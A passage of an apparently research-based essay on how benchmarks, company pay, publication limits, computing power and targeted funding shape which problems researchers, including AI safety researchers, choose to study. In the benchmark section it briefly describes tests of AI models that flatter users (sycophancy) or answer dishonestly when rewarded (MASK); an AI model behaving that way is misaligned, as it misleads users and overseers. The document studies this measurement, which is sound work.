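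Performance appeared as a value in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation (working on new data) in 89 per cent, quantitative evidence in 85 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Only 15 per cent explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 68 per cent mentioned no social need or effect. One paper discussed possible negative consequences, and another mentioned that there might be some.

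These figures are out of date, because the newest papers are from 2019, when safety papers were still very rare. Birhane and colleagues also deliberately chose influential papers, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary ones. Researchers write these passages to persuade reviewers, so someone who chose a project for its medical uses may have left them out because the conference's reviewers had never seemed interested in them.

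A much larger study covers more recent work but in less depth. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in computer vision and other AI subfields stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, while those in operating systems and computer architecture stressed efficiency and performance. Abstracts in interdisciplinary subjects, including the ethics of computing, were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty.

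Over the decade, AI abstracts put more emphasis on seven of the ten values. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authors had learned to state their values more clearly, so the change may not mean they chose different problems. Because the study compares emphasis across fields, it can't show whether the share of papers that explain their use to society has risen above the 15 per cent that Birhane and colleagues found. Neither study can show that benchmarks caused the patterns it found, since researchers who already valued performance would also build benchmarks to measure it.

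### Neglected genes

It is hard to tell whether machine learning researchers choose a problem because it matters or because it is easy to work on, since nobody has an independent measure of how much each problem matters. Human genes allow a better test. Databases cover the roughly 20,000 that code for proteins, recording their physical properties, their links to disease and the papers about them.

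Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes. They trained a program to predict from these features alone how many papers had been written about each gene. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers, where 1 would mean the program ranked every gene correctly. Just 15 features did almost as well (0.61), including the length of the gene and the amount of its product in the body's tissues. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods.

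Earlier research mattered as well. Adding the number of papers on equivalent genes in other organisms, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87. The 16 per cent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015.

Scientists did not ignore importance. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show certain genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or trait in surveys of many people's DNA. But they received about thirteen times as much attention as the least studied genes. The correlation of 0.64 doesn't measure ease alone, because one of the 15 features is how poorly people tolerate mutations in a gene, which is also a sign of its importance.

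Some neglect may be hard to avoid. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* that little-studied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active and confined to fewer tissues. Studying a gene that has no counterpart in mice, or is active in only one kind of cell, requires more specialised experiments.

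Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, however, because modern experiments often detect neglected genes. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) found that scientists tend to leave these genes out when they summarise their results. In 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment. The titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, and those were much better studied than the rest. Later papers that cited these studies also mostly favoured well-known genes.

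Since 2001, papers on less studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones, although Richardson and colleagues found no clear advantage or penalty for large experiments of this kind. Citation counts therefore do not support the fear that work on less studied genes will be ignored, though that fear would be a natural reason to avoid them. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey similarly overestimated the penalty for losing a race.

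Richardson and colleagues tested which yes-or-no factors predicted whether a gene appeared in a paper's title or abstract. The best predictor was whether a shared catalogue held a plasmid for the gene, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with it. A plasmid makes the next experiment easier, much as a benchmark does. But Richardson and colleagues suspect that the catalogue may partly reflect which genes people already study. The same doubt applies to benchmarks, because researchers build them for problems they care about. A popular problem will therefore tend to have a benchmark whether or not the benchmark made it popular.

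AI tools may now be drawing researchers in other sciences further toward well-supplied topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. To compare the breadth of their work, Hao and colleagues represented each paper's title and abstract as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for the others.

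The narrowing seems to occur mainly because AI works best where data are plentiful. Neither funding nor a topic's earlier impact had much to do with how often scientists used AI on it. But the narrowing is small, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They also left out computer science, so their result is only indirect evidence about machine learning. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI scores higher on novelty. Both findings could be true, since individually original papers can still cluster around the same data-rich subjects.

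### Contests as a lever

People might also use benchmarks deliberately to draw researchers to a problem. One of the longest-running tests of this idea is CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that structural biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers release the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured shapes. About 35 groups took part in the first contest, and more than 200 were taking part by 2002.

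Outsiders could also enter the contest. Google DeepMind had no tradition of structural biology, but the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, quoted by Koch and Peterson, thought the problem was a good fit because it already had "clear objectives and metrics". DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold twice and effectively solved the prediction task on the second attempt, in 2020.

The entry figures can't show how much of this effort CASP created. Many entrants already worked on protein structure, and computers and databases of known proteins improved enormously over the same years. There is also no equally important and equally solvable problem without a contest to compare it with. The contest ran for 25 years before anyone solved the task, so even a very good benchmark may depend on advances elsewhere. Koch and Peterson point out that predicting a protein's final shape has not explained how it folds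 into that shape. A safety benchmark could have the same weakness if developers learned to get high scores without understanding why their models behaved well.

AlphaFold then shifted problem choice in the opposite direction to the one Hao and colleagues describe. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) report that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Supplying the missing data seems to have made neglected proteins worth studying. Early drug development has not shifted toward these proteins so far, so easier access to information was not enough to redirect everyone.

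Public competitions for encryption standards work differently, because nobody can score security directly. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST asked for a new cipher, a method of scrambling data. It accepted and published 15 candidates, and cryptographers spent the next two years trying to break one another's designs before NIST chose a winner in 2000. A competition for hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints of files, opened in 2007 and drew 64 entries. NIST's call for methods that could withstand quantum computers drew 82 submissions by its 2017 deadline.

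Cryptographers could win recognition in these contests for breaking a rival's design as well as for submitting their own. In 2022, two researchers broke a leading candidate called SIKE, which had been under public scrutiny for almost five years. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Until then, SIKE might have scored well on a numerical measure of security.

The rising number of entries is weak evidence that the contests attracted people to cryptography. The three competitions covered different problems, the field was already growing, and many entrants would have designed ciphers or hash functions anyway. The winning design could also become the standard for much of the world's software, a prize that no machine learning leaderboard can offer. Still, the contests show that researchers can organise a large shared effort around a safety-like property without reducing it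 to one number, provided that failures are easy to recognise.

### Can a benchmark measure safety?

If scores attract researchers, safety research should be most common where progress is easy to score. Adversarial robustness, once the largest safety subfield, fits this pattern because researchers can count how often an attack succeeds. The scarcity of papers on agent foundations fits too, because that subfield has hardly any agreed tests. But interpretability has since become the largest subfield without a benchmark nearly as influential as ImageNet. Researchers will therefore take up a problem that lacks such a benchmark if they have other reasons to.

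A safety benchmark may also attract people to the wrong work. Ren and colleagues tested this by calculating how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the results on a common scale. Each model's capability score is then

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

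Here z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's results on the 12 benchmarks. The weights w₁ to w₁₂ are chosen to spread the models' scores out as much as possible, subject to a limit on the weights' overall size. The single score C captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the rank correlation between C and each safety score.

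| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
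| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks.

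The choice of formula can determine what a benchmark measures. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of language models, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20.

A safety benchmark is less effective at drawing researchers to safety problems when its scores correlate highly with capability. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score by five points. If a company's next model gains ten points just by being larger, the researcher's contribution will look small, and the company can present its ordinary progress as safety work. Google DeepMind has reported results on the unambiguous questions in BBQ as a safety measure, although BBQ includes them only for comparison and scores on them correlate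 with capability at 0.77.

There are reasons not to read too much into these figures. A correlation across existing models depends on what their developers tried to improve. If nobody had worked on truthfulness separately, it would rise with capability even if a researcher could improve it alone. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. The models they tested were also much weaker than current ones, so the figures may have changed.

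At least one newer benchmark seems to avoid the problem. In 2025 several of the same researchers released MASK, which tries to separate honesty from knowledge. MASK asks a model neutral questions to find out what it normally answers, then puts it in a situation that rewards a different answer. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, so a developer could not expect to raise the honesty score just by building a bigger model.

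One success doesn't show how newer safety benchmarks perform as a group. To find out, someone would have to repeat the calculation with current models and the tests developers now use. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be separate from capability, and recommend that the makers of every new safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability.

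## How do company jobs, pay and computing power shape the choice?

A university researcher who wants to work on a safety problem that has no good benchmark can usually do so, at some risk to their career. A company researcher also needs a manager to agree. The company decides how many people to hire for each kind of work, what to pay them, what they may publish and who can use its computers and unreleased models.

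### Jobs and pay

Companies have become the main employers of AI specialists. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. The share of the largest AI models built by companies rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

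The movement into companies has since levelled off. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows where people went after finishing AI doctorates, based on a survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
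| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The number joining companies barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while the number staying in academia rose by 84 per cent. The totals include both temporary and permanent posts, so some of those who stayed may have taken temporary ones. An extra 66 academics a year is too few to explain much of the rise in safety papers.

Companies built over 90 per cent of notable new models in 2025, according to the United Nations University. Companies also pay far more than universities. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

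Shares can be worth more than the salary. In 2025, OpenAI's London office paid its 110 staff £87 million in wages and gave them shares worth £168 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. The average was £2.3 million per person, about twice the previous year's. Researchers get the highest pay in the office, which also employs people in sales and government relations. Hale (2026) similarly reports, in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month.

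In July 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁明亮 (2026) recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that the chief executive of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making large offers. But a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

宁明亮 argues that companies base these salaries on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Training a leading model can cost over $100 million, so someone who makes training more efficient can save many times an ordinary salary. By that reasoning, capability specialists should earn more than safety specialists, because most safety research doesn't make training cheaper.

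None of these pay figures separates safety staff from capability staff, so they can't show whether companies pay one group less. A fair test would compare safety and capability staff of the same grade and experience. The pay gap between companies and universities could draw safety researchers into industry as easily as capability researchers. Pay may therefore favour capability problems mainly because companies have more capability jobs. Olson found that safety staff made up 3.4 per cent of all employees at four companies, which suggests that capability jobs are more common, although many of the other employees are not researchers.

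Pay in shares may also affect people after they join. Two-thirds of pay at OpenAI's London office was in shares, whose value depends on the company's commercial success. A safety researcher with a large holding could lose money by persuading the company to delay a profitable product.

High pay does not guarantee that researchers stay. 宁明亮 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent. The figures don't show why people left Meta, but many evidently had other options.

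### What freedom to publish is worth

Researchers who want credit from their peers have a reason to avoid companies that restrict publication. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) measured how much pay biologists had to give up for a job that let them publish.

The obvious method is to compare salaries at companies that allow publication with salaries at companies that don't. This is misleading if the best scientists get both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person. The survey, which ran from 1998 to 1999, included 66 biologists who had received at least two research offers each, 166 in all. The basic equation is

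ln(wᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + b × Sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the salary in offer j to scientist i, and aᵢ covers everything about the scientist that stays the same from one offer to the next, such as ability. Sᵢⱼ is 1 if the employer allows publication and 0 if it doesn't, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the salary the other terms don't explain. b measures how salary changes, for the same person, when a job allows publication.

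Stern's coefficient for permission to publish, b, was 0.03 when differences between scientists were ignored, too small to distinguish from zero. Accounting for those differences changed b to −0.27, meaning that offers with permission to publish paid about a quarter less. On a salary of $60,000, roughly the average in the survey, that is about $15,000 a year. Offers with more freedom to choose projects also seemed to pay less. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 ranked the best-paid one highest for that freedom.

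The estimate depends on very few cases. More than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so at most about a dozen of the 123 with usable salary data forbade it. The pay difference was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out academic jobs.

Later surveys suggest that the value scientists place on publishing varies widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about jobs with and without the right to publish. Some would hardly give up that right at any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who trained at leading institutions, or who thought themselves especially able, wanted more money in exchange.

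A company that restricts publication can therefore avoid paying extra by hiring people who don't care about publishing. However, *The Price of Silence*, a related study of 1,400 young life scientists by Sauermann and Roach, notes that such a company may fail to attract the best researchers. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia.

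A 25 per cent premium would be small compared with the gap between AI company and university salaries, so a company could still hire researchers while keeping their work secret. But secrecy could affect who joins. In the 2014 survey, candidates who valued publishing as a way to contribute to society put a higher price on it, and many people go into safety research to make that kind of contribution. A safety method also does less good if only one company knows about it.

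Restrictions on publishing can influence what people work on once they have joined a company. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look to outsiders. People were reluctant to put months into a project if they expected the reviewers to block it. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same article thought the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, the reviews discourage research on dangers in particular. But these are anonymous accounts from one company, and competition gives companies a strong reason to keep capability results secret as well.

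### Computing power and unreleased models

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a few graphics processors. By 2025, according to the publication Transformer, training one of the most advanced models took more than 100,000 processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models.

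Outsiders also know less than they used to about how companies make these models. UNU reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code and dataset size for several of their largest models. A university researcher can question a company's chatbot, but usually can't inspect its internal calculations or find out which part of its training caused a fault.

A lack of computing power does not necessarily push researchers towards capability problems. Someone who can't afford to train a large model has little chance of setting a capability record, and may do better studying attacks on chatbots or the interpretability of small models. This would fit the growth in safety papers from outside the companies. Other safety problems are much harder to study without access to large models. Testing a dangerous system before its release requires the developer's permission,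 and a safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

A company job doesn't guarantee access either. Some employees report having little more access than academics have, so a researcher may join a company for its models and then have to compete with product teams to use them.

### Managers' decisions and company promises

Managers divide staff and computing power under pressure from rivals. If one company moves a tenth of its computing power from its next product to safety research and its competitors don't, it may release a weaker product and lose customers. The companies might all prefer that everyone make this change, but none might want to go first.

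Commercial pressure seems to have grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that the company still had room for research with no commercial use even as it began building a business. He thought it would probably be harder now to stay insulated from commercial pressure.

Companies sometimes promise to protect safety research from this pressure. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month that the team had never had close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders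 had repeatedly refused its requests for processors.

The pledge included no yearly amount, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had time to keep it. This also made the pledge hard to enforce, because a researcher who had joined the team for the 20 per cent could not have named a date by which the company had broken it.

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. The change could give safety researchers more say in how OpenAI trains its models. It could also make them depend on a manager whose success is easier to judge by the next model's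 abilities than by accidents prevented.

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's job was to report on products about to launch, so his account is better evidence about deadlines than about how OpenAI's researchers choose problems.

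On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic is still running smaller experiments and other companies have not stopped training. The delay could have a larger effect on which problems researchers choose, which the forecast does not cover, if it lets people who would have been busy with the new model spend six weeks on safety.

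### Should safety researchers join these companies?

Some people who worry about AI think safety researchers should refuse to work for its leading developers. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell more useful systems. A visible safety team also helps them recruit idealistic staff and reassure politicians. Once a researcher has joined, a manager can make them choose between doing product work and losing their job.

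The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which advertises posts at these companies, disagreed, replying that even non-safety posts can be the best step for some people. It also advises people to be extremely careful before joining an organisation that might do great harm. After an earlier complaint from Ellen, it had removed one advertisement because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original listing.

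One commenter argued that if safety-minded people turn these jobs down, companies will fill them with people who are less skilled and less concerned. The commenter also thought a worried engineer on a capability team might have more influence than someone in the safety department, whose warnings colleagues expect and can easily dismiss. Safety staff also may not know about everything the company is developing.

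Ellen answered that this considers only one person's decision at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the jobs, a whole community might conclude that the companies were not keeping their side of the bargain.

The effect of refusing a company job depends on how easily the company can find someone else. If a well-qualified substitute is available, one person's decision to refuse or accept changes little. If safety specialists are scarce, a refusal may leave useful research undone. But scarcity would also give specialists real bargaining power as a group, so the case for refusing together is strongest in the same situation where refusing alone is hardest to justify.

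Robinson ended three and a half years at OpenAI believing that its culture was broken, which should lower expectations of what one insider can achieve. But an outsider could not have given the same account of how the company prepares for a launch. People who want to do fast-moving safety research without working for a company that sells AI products can work at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

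### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A company can assign AI systems to a research topic directly, which changes the problem of attracting people to safety.

Moving an AI system to a safety problem takes only new instructions and a share of the computing budget. The system has no career to protect, so the priority rule and the pivot penalty don't directly affect what it works on, though they still affect the people who supervise it. Choosing problems for AI systems is largely a matter of deciding how to allocate computing power.

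Even if no researcher changes topic, how managers assign AI systems' work could greatly alter the amount of safety research. Suppose people lead 74 per cent of a company's research and AI systems lead the other 26 per cent. If a fifth of the people's part and a twentieth of the systems' part go to safety, safety makes up about 16 per cent of the total. If the systems' part grew to 75 per cent and these fractions stayed the same, safety would fall to just under 9 per cent. If managers then assigned half of the systems' part to safety, it would rise to over 42 per cent.

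Managers have reasons to give AI systems mostly capability problems. A system can try hundreds of small changes to a training method and keep the ones that raise a benchmark score. It can search for attacks on a safeguard in much the same way, but when a safety problem has no reliable score, people have to judge whether each result is sound. A shortage of people qualified to do this could limit safety research even when computing power is plentiful. Competition also matters as much here as in hiring, because processors working on safety can't be used for the next product.

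Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. This could favour safety by giving safety teams sole use of the company's best research system for those two weeks, though how much they get done will depend on how much computing power their managers give them.

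## Can targeted funding redirect researchers?

A company can tell its staff to work on a safety problem, but a government agency or charity usually has to offer money for work on it and see who applies. This works only if researchers will leave their existing topics for an amount the funder can afford.

### The price of a small change of topic

The best estimate of that amount comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost any project related to health. The agency also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a specific subject. One sought new technology for studying the microbes in the human body.

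NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. Members of Congress also have some influence, because they ask for research on particular diseases. But a request rarely covers a single topic. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader request on dangerous microbes. Broad requests let more scientists apply without moving far from their usual work.

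To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each request with the scientist's earlier papers. The comparison used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. Each document gets a weight for every topic, which is higher if the document mentions the topic often and if few other documents do. The similarity of two documents is

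Sim(a, b) = w₁ₐ × w₁ᵦ + w₂ₐ × w₂ᵦ + …

where w₁ₐ is the weight of topic 1 in document a, w₁ᵦ its weight in document b, and so on. Rare topics count for much more than common ones. If two documents share a topic that is 100 times rarer than another they share, and mention both equally often, the rare one adds 100 times as much to the score.

Myers then modelled each scientist's decision about each request, which gave more than 20 million pairs of scientists and requests. In simplified form,

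chance of applying = F(s) + G(p) + d × n + other factors

Here s is the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work, p is the money set aside, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. F and G describe how much similarity and money matter, and d is negative because rivals discourage scientists.

The model accounts for rivals because a larger sum attracts more of them, which makes the money's appeal look weaker than it is. Nobody records how many rivals a scientist expects, so Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying and, for each scientist, added up the chances of all the others. In one version of the analysis, accounting for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by almost three-quarters.

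Using the estimates of F and G, Myers calculated that making up for a loss of one standard deviation in similarity required a fourfold increase in the funding a scientist could expect. The abstract of a 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar amount, so the fourfold ratio, which Myers repeats in the published appendix, is the safer figure.

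One standard deviation is not a large move. Suppose a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project. The average next project in the NIH data would be about as different from the Zika work as testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would want four times the expected funding to choose that project over the dengue vaccine.

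Requests for grant applications mostly attract scientists who already work on similar topics. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to any given request. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a request affected a scientist's chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

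The fourfold figure may overstate the cost of switching topics. The NIH often requests research on subjects that scientists have neglected, sometimes perhaps because they find them dull or unpromising. Part of the extra money would then compensate scientists for doing work they dislike, as well as for switching. A funder has to cover both, but the first part may be smaller in AI safety, because many researchers could find a safety problem close to their current work that interests them.

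Myers concluded in the published paper that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them are more productive. These grants were about 8 per cent larger than open grants, and between 12 and 22 per cent larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. In the earlier working paper, Myers had found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar". There was also no clear difference in the standing of the journals that published results from the two kinds of grant. Productive scientists would presumably have produced a lot on another subject too, so the case for paying them to move still depends on how much the neglected subject matters.

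Withdrawing money can also change what people study, at least for a while. After President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, American scientists fell 30 to 40 per cent behind their foreign counterparts in publishing on the subject. They later recovered, largely by collaborating with people abroad (Myers, 2016, *The Direction of Biomedical Science*).

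### Larger and longer grants

A funder could instead give researchers more money or more time and hope that they use it to try something new. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this idea by surveying 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities. Each professor imagined receiving a grant for any research they liked. The grant's size varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length from two to ten years. The professors then chose from a list of five changes the two most important ones the grant would allow them to make.

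| Change | Share who picked it | Effect of a grant ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +6 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +4 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −6 points |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | −4 points |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | −1 point |

The last column follows from Myers and Tham's regression estimates. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work and, if anything, less likely to start something unrelated. The second effect could be chance, because it was no longer statistically significant once Myers and Tham corrected for the number of comparisons. They suggest that a new direction may need scarce inputs, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, so a small sum is enough to explore it but a large one is hard to spend.

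Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. An assistant professor who faces a tenure decision in three years gains little from a seven-year grant. Professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year.

All these effects are small. Funders rarely consider making a grant ten times larger, and a more realistic change of 15 to 30 per cent in size or length would shift the professors' choices by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than what the winners do with it.

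Only 3.3 per cent of the professors emailed completed the survey, though those who did resembled the rest in funding and publications. Their answers are also predictions about hypothetical grants, and a professor who received $2 million might behave differently. The grants came with no conditions, so the survey can't show how professors would respond to a large sum reserved for one subject.

### Freedom to change direction

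The most encouraging evidence that funding can redirect researchers comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation that funds biomedical scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared its investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH funding.

The NIH typically funded specific projects for three to five years, and its reviewers wanted promising results before they approved one. In 1980 they advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of three proposed projects, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all of the grant into it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. If the project had failed, the NIH would probably have ended the funding.

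The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people instead of projects. It usually appointed investigators for five years and renewed most of them at least once. Its first review was lenient about failure, and anyone it did not renew received money for two more years. Investigators could abandon a failing idea without asking permission.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled the investigators'. The investigators published 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The subject keywords on their papers also changed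 more after the appointment.

So established researchers did move, and the change in keywords and the extra failures suggest they were not just relabelling their old work. But the institute may have picked people who were about to do something original anyway, and statistical weighting can correct only for recorded differences. Its investigators also had generous budgets and the prestige of the appointment. According to the blog Nintil, the effect seems too large to be true, and the model probably would not work beyond a small elite.

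Even if the effect is real, the investigators chose their new directions themselves, so a funder who gave machine learning professors the same freedom might get bolder research on capabilities.

### A reserved share and better tools

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, used a much more direct method. Its American leaders reserved 3 per cent of the budget, and later 5 per cent at the NIH, for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications, including the privacy of genetic information and whether insurers or employers might use it to discriminate.

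The reserved share meant this research did not have to compete with sequencing for money, and its funding grew with the main budget. The programme did more to build a separate field alongside genetics than to redirect geneticists. Most of the money went to lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and specialists in medical ethics, many of whom were new to genetics. Some had already been writing about genetic testing and could continue that work under a new heading. Geneticists took part, but few had a reason to give up sequencing, since the other 95 per cent of the budget still paid for it.

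A similar share of an AI budget would probably attract newcomers in the same way. That could work well for research on law or public attitudes, but it would work less well for problems that require experience training large models, because the people with that experience would still have most of the budget to spend on capabilities.

The NIH tried a third approach with its Illuminating the Druggable Genome programme, which began in 2014. The programme focused on little-studied proteins from families that drugs can often act on, such as the ion channels that let charged particles through a cell's outer membrane. It paid established teams to collect data on these proteins and make research tools for other laboratories to use. It also offered small grants for early experiments.

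This approach suits the problem well because scientists seem to neglect many genes for lack of tools to study them. It also requires little change from researchers, since a laboratory that already studies one ion channel can add a neglected one without learning a new science. The researchers who moved were therefore probably established ones who stayed close to their earlier work, and a laboratory could easily have presented a project it already had in mind as work on a neglected protein.

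The programme classifies proteins as obscure based partly on how many papers mention them and how many antibodies are available for studying them. A protein can therefore leave the list because the programme's own teams worked on it, even if nobody else changed topic, so counting the proteins that are still obscure would not show how much the programme changed. A better test would follow laboratories outside the programme and compare the proteins it covered with equally obscure ones it left out. AlphaFold drew basic research towards proteins with no known structure, which makes it at least plausible that free information can redirect researchers who never receive a grant.

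### Money for AI safety

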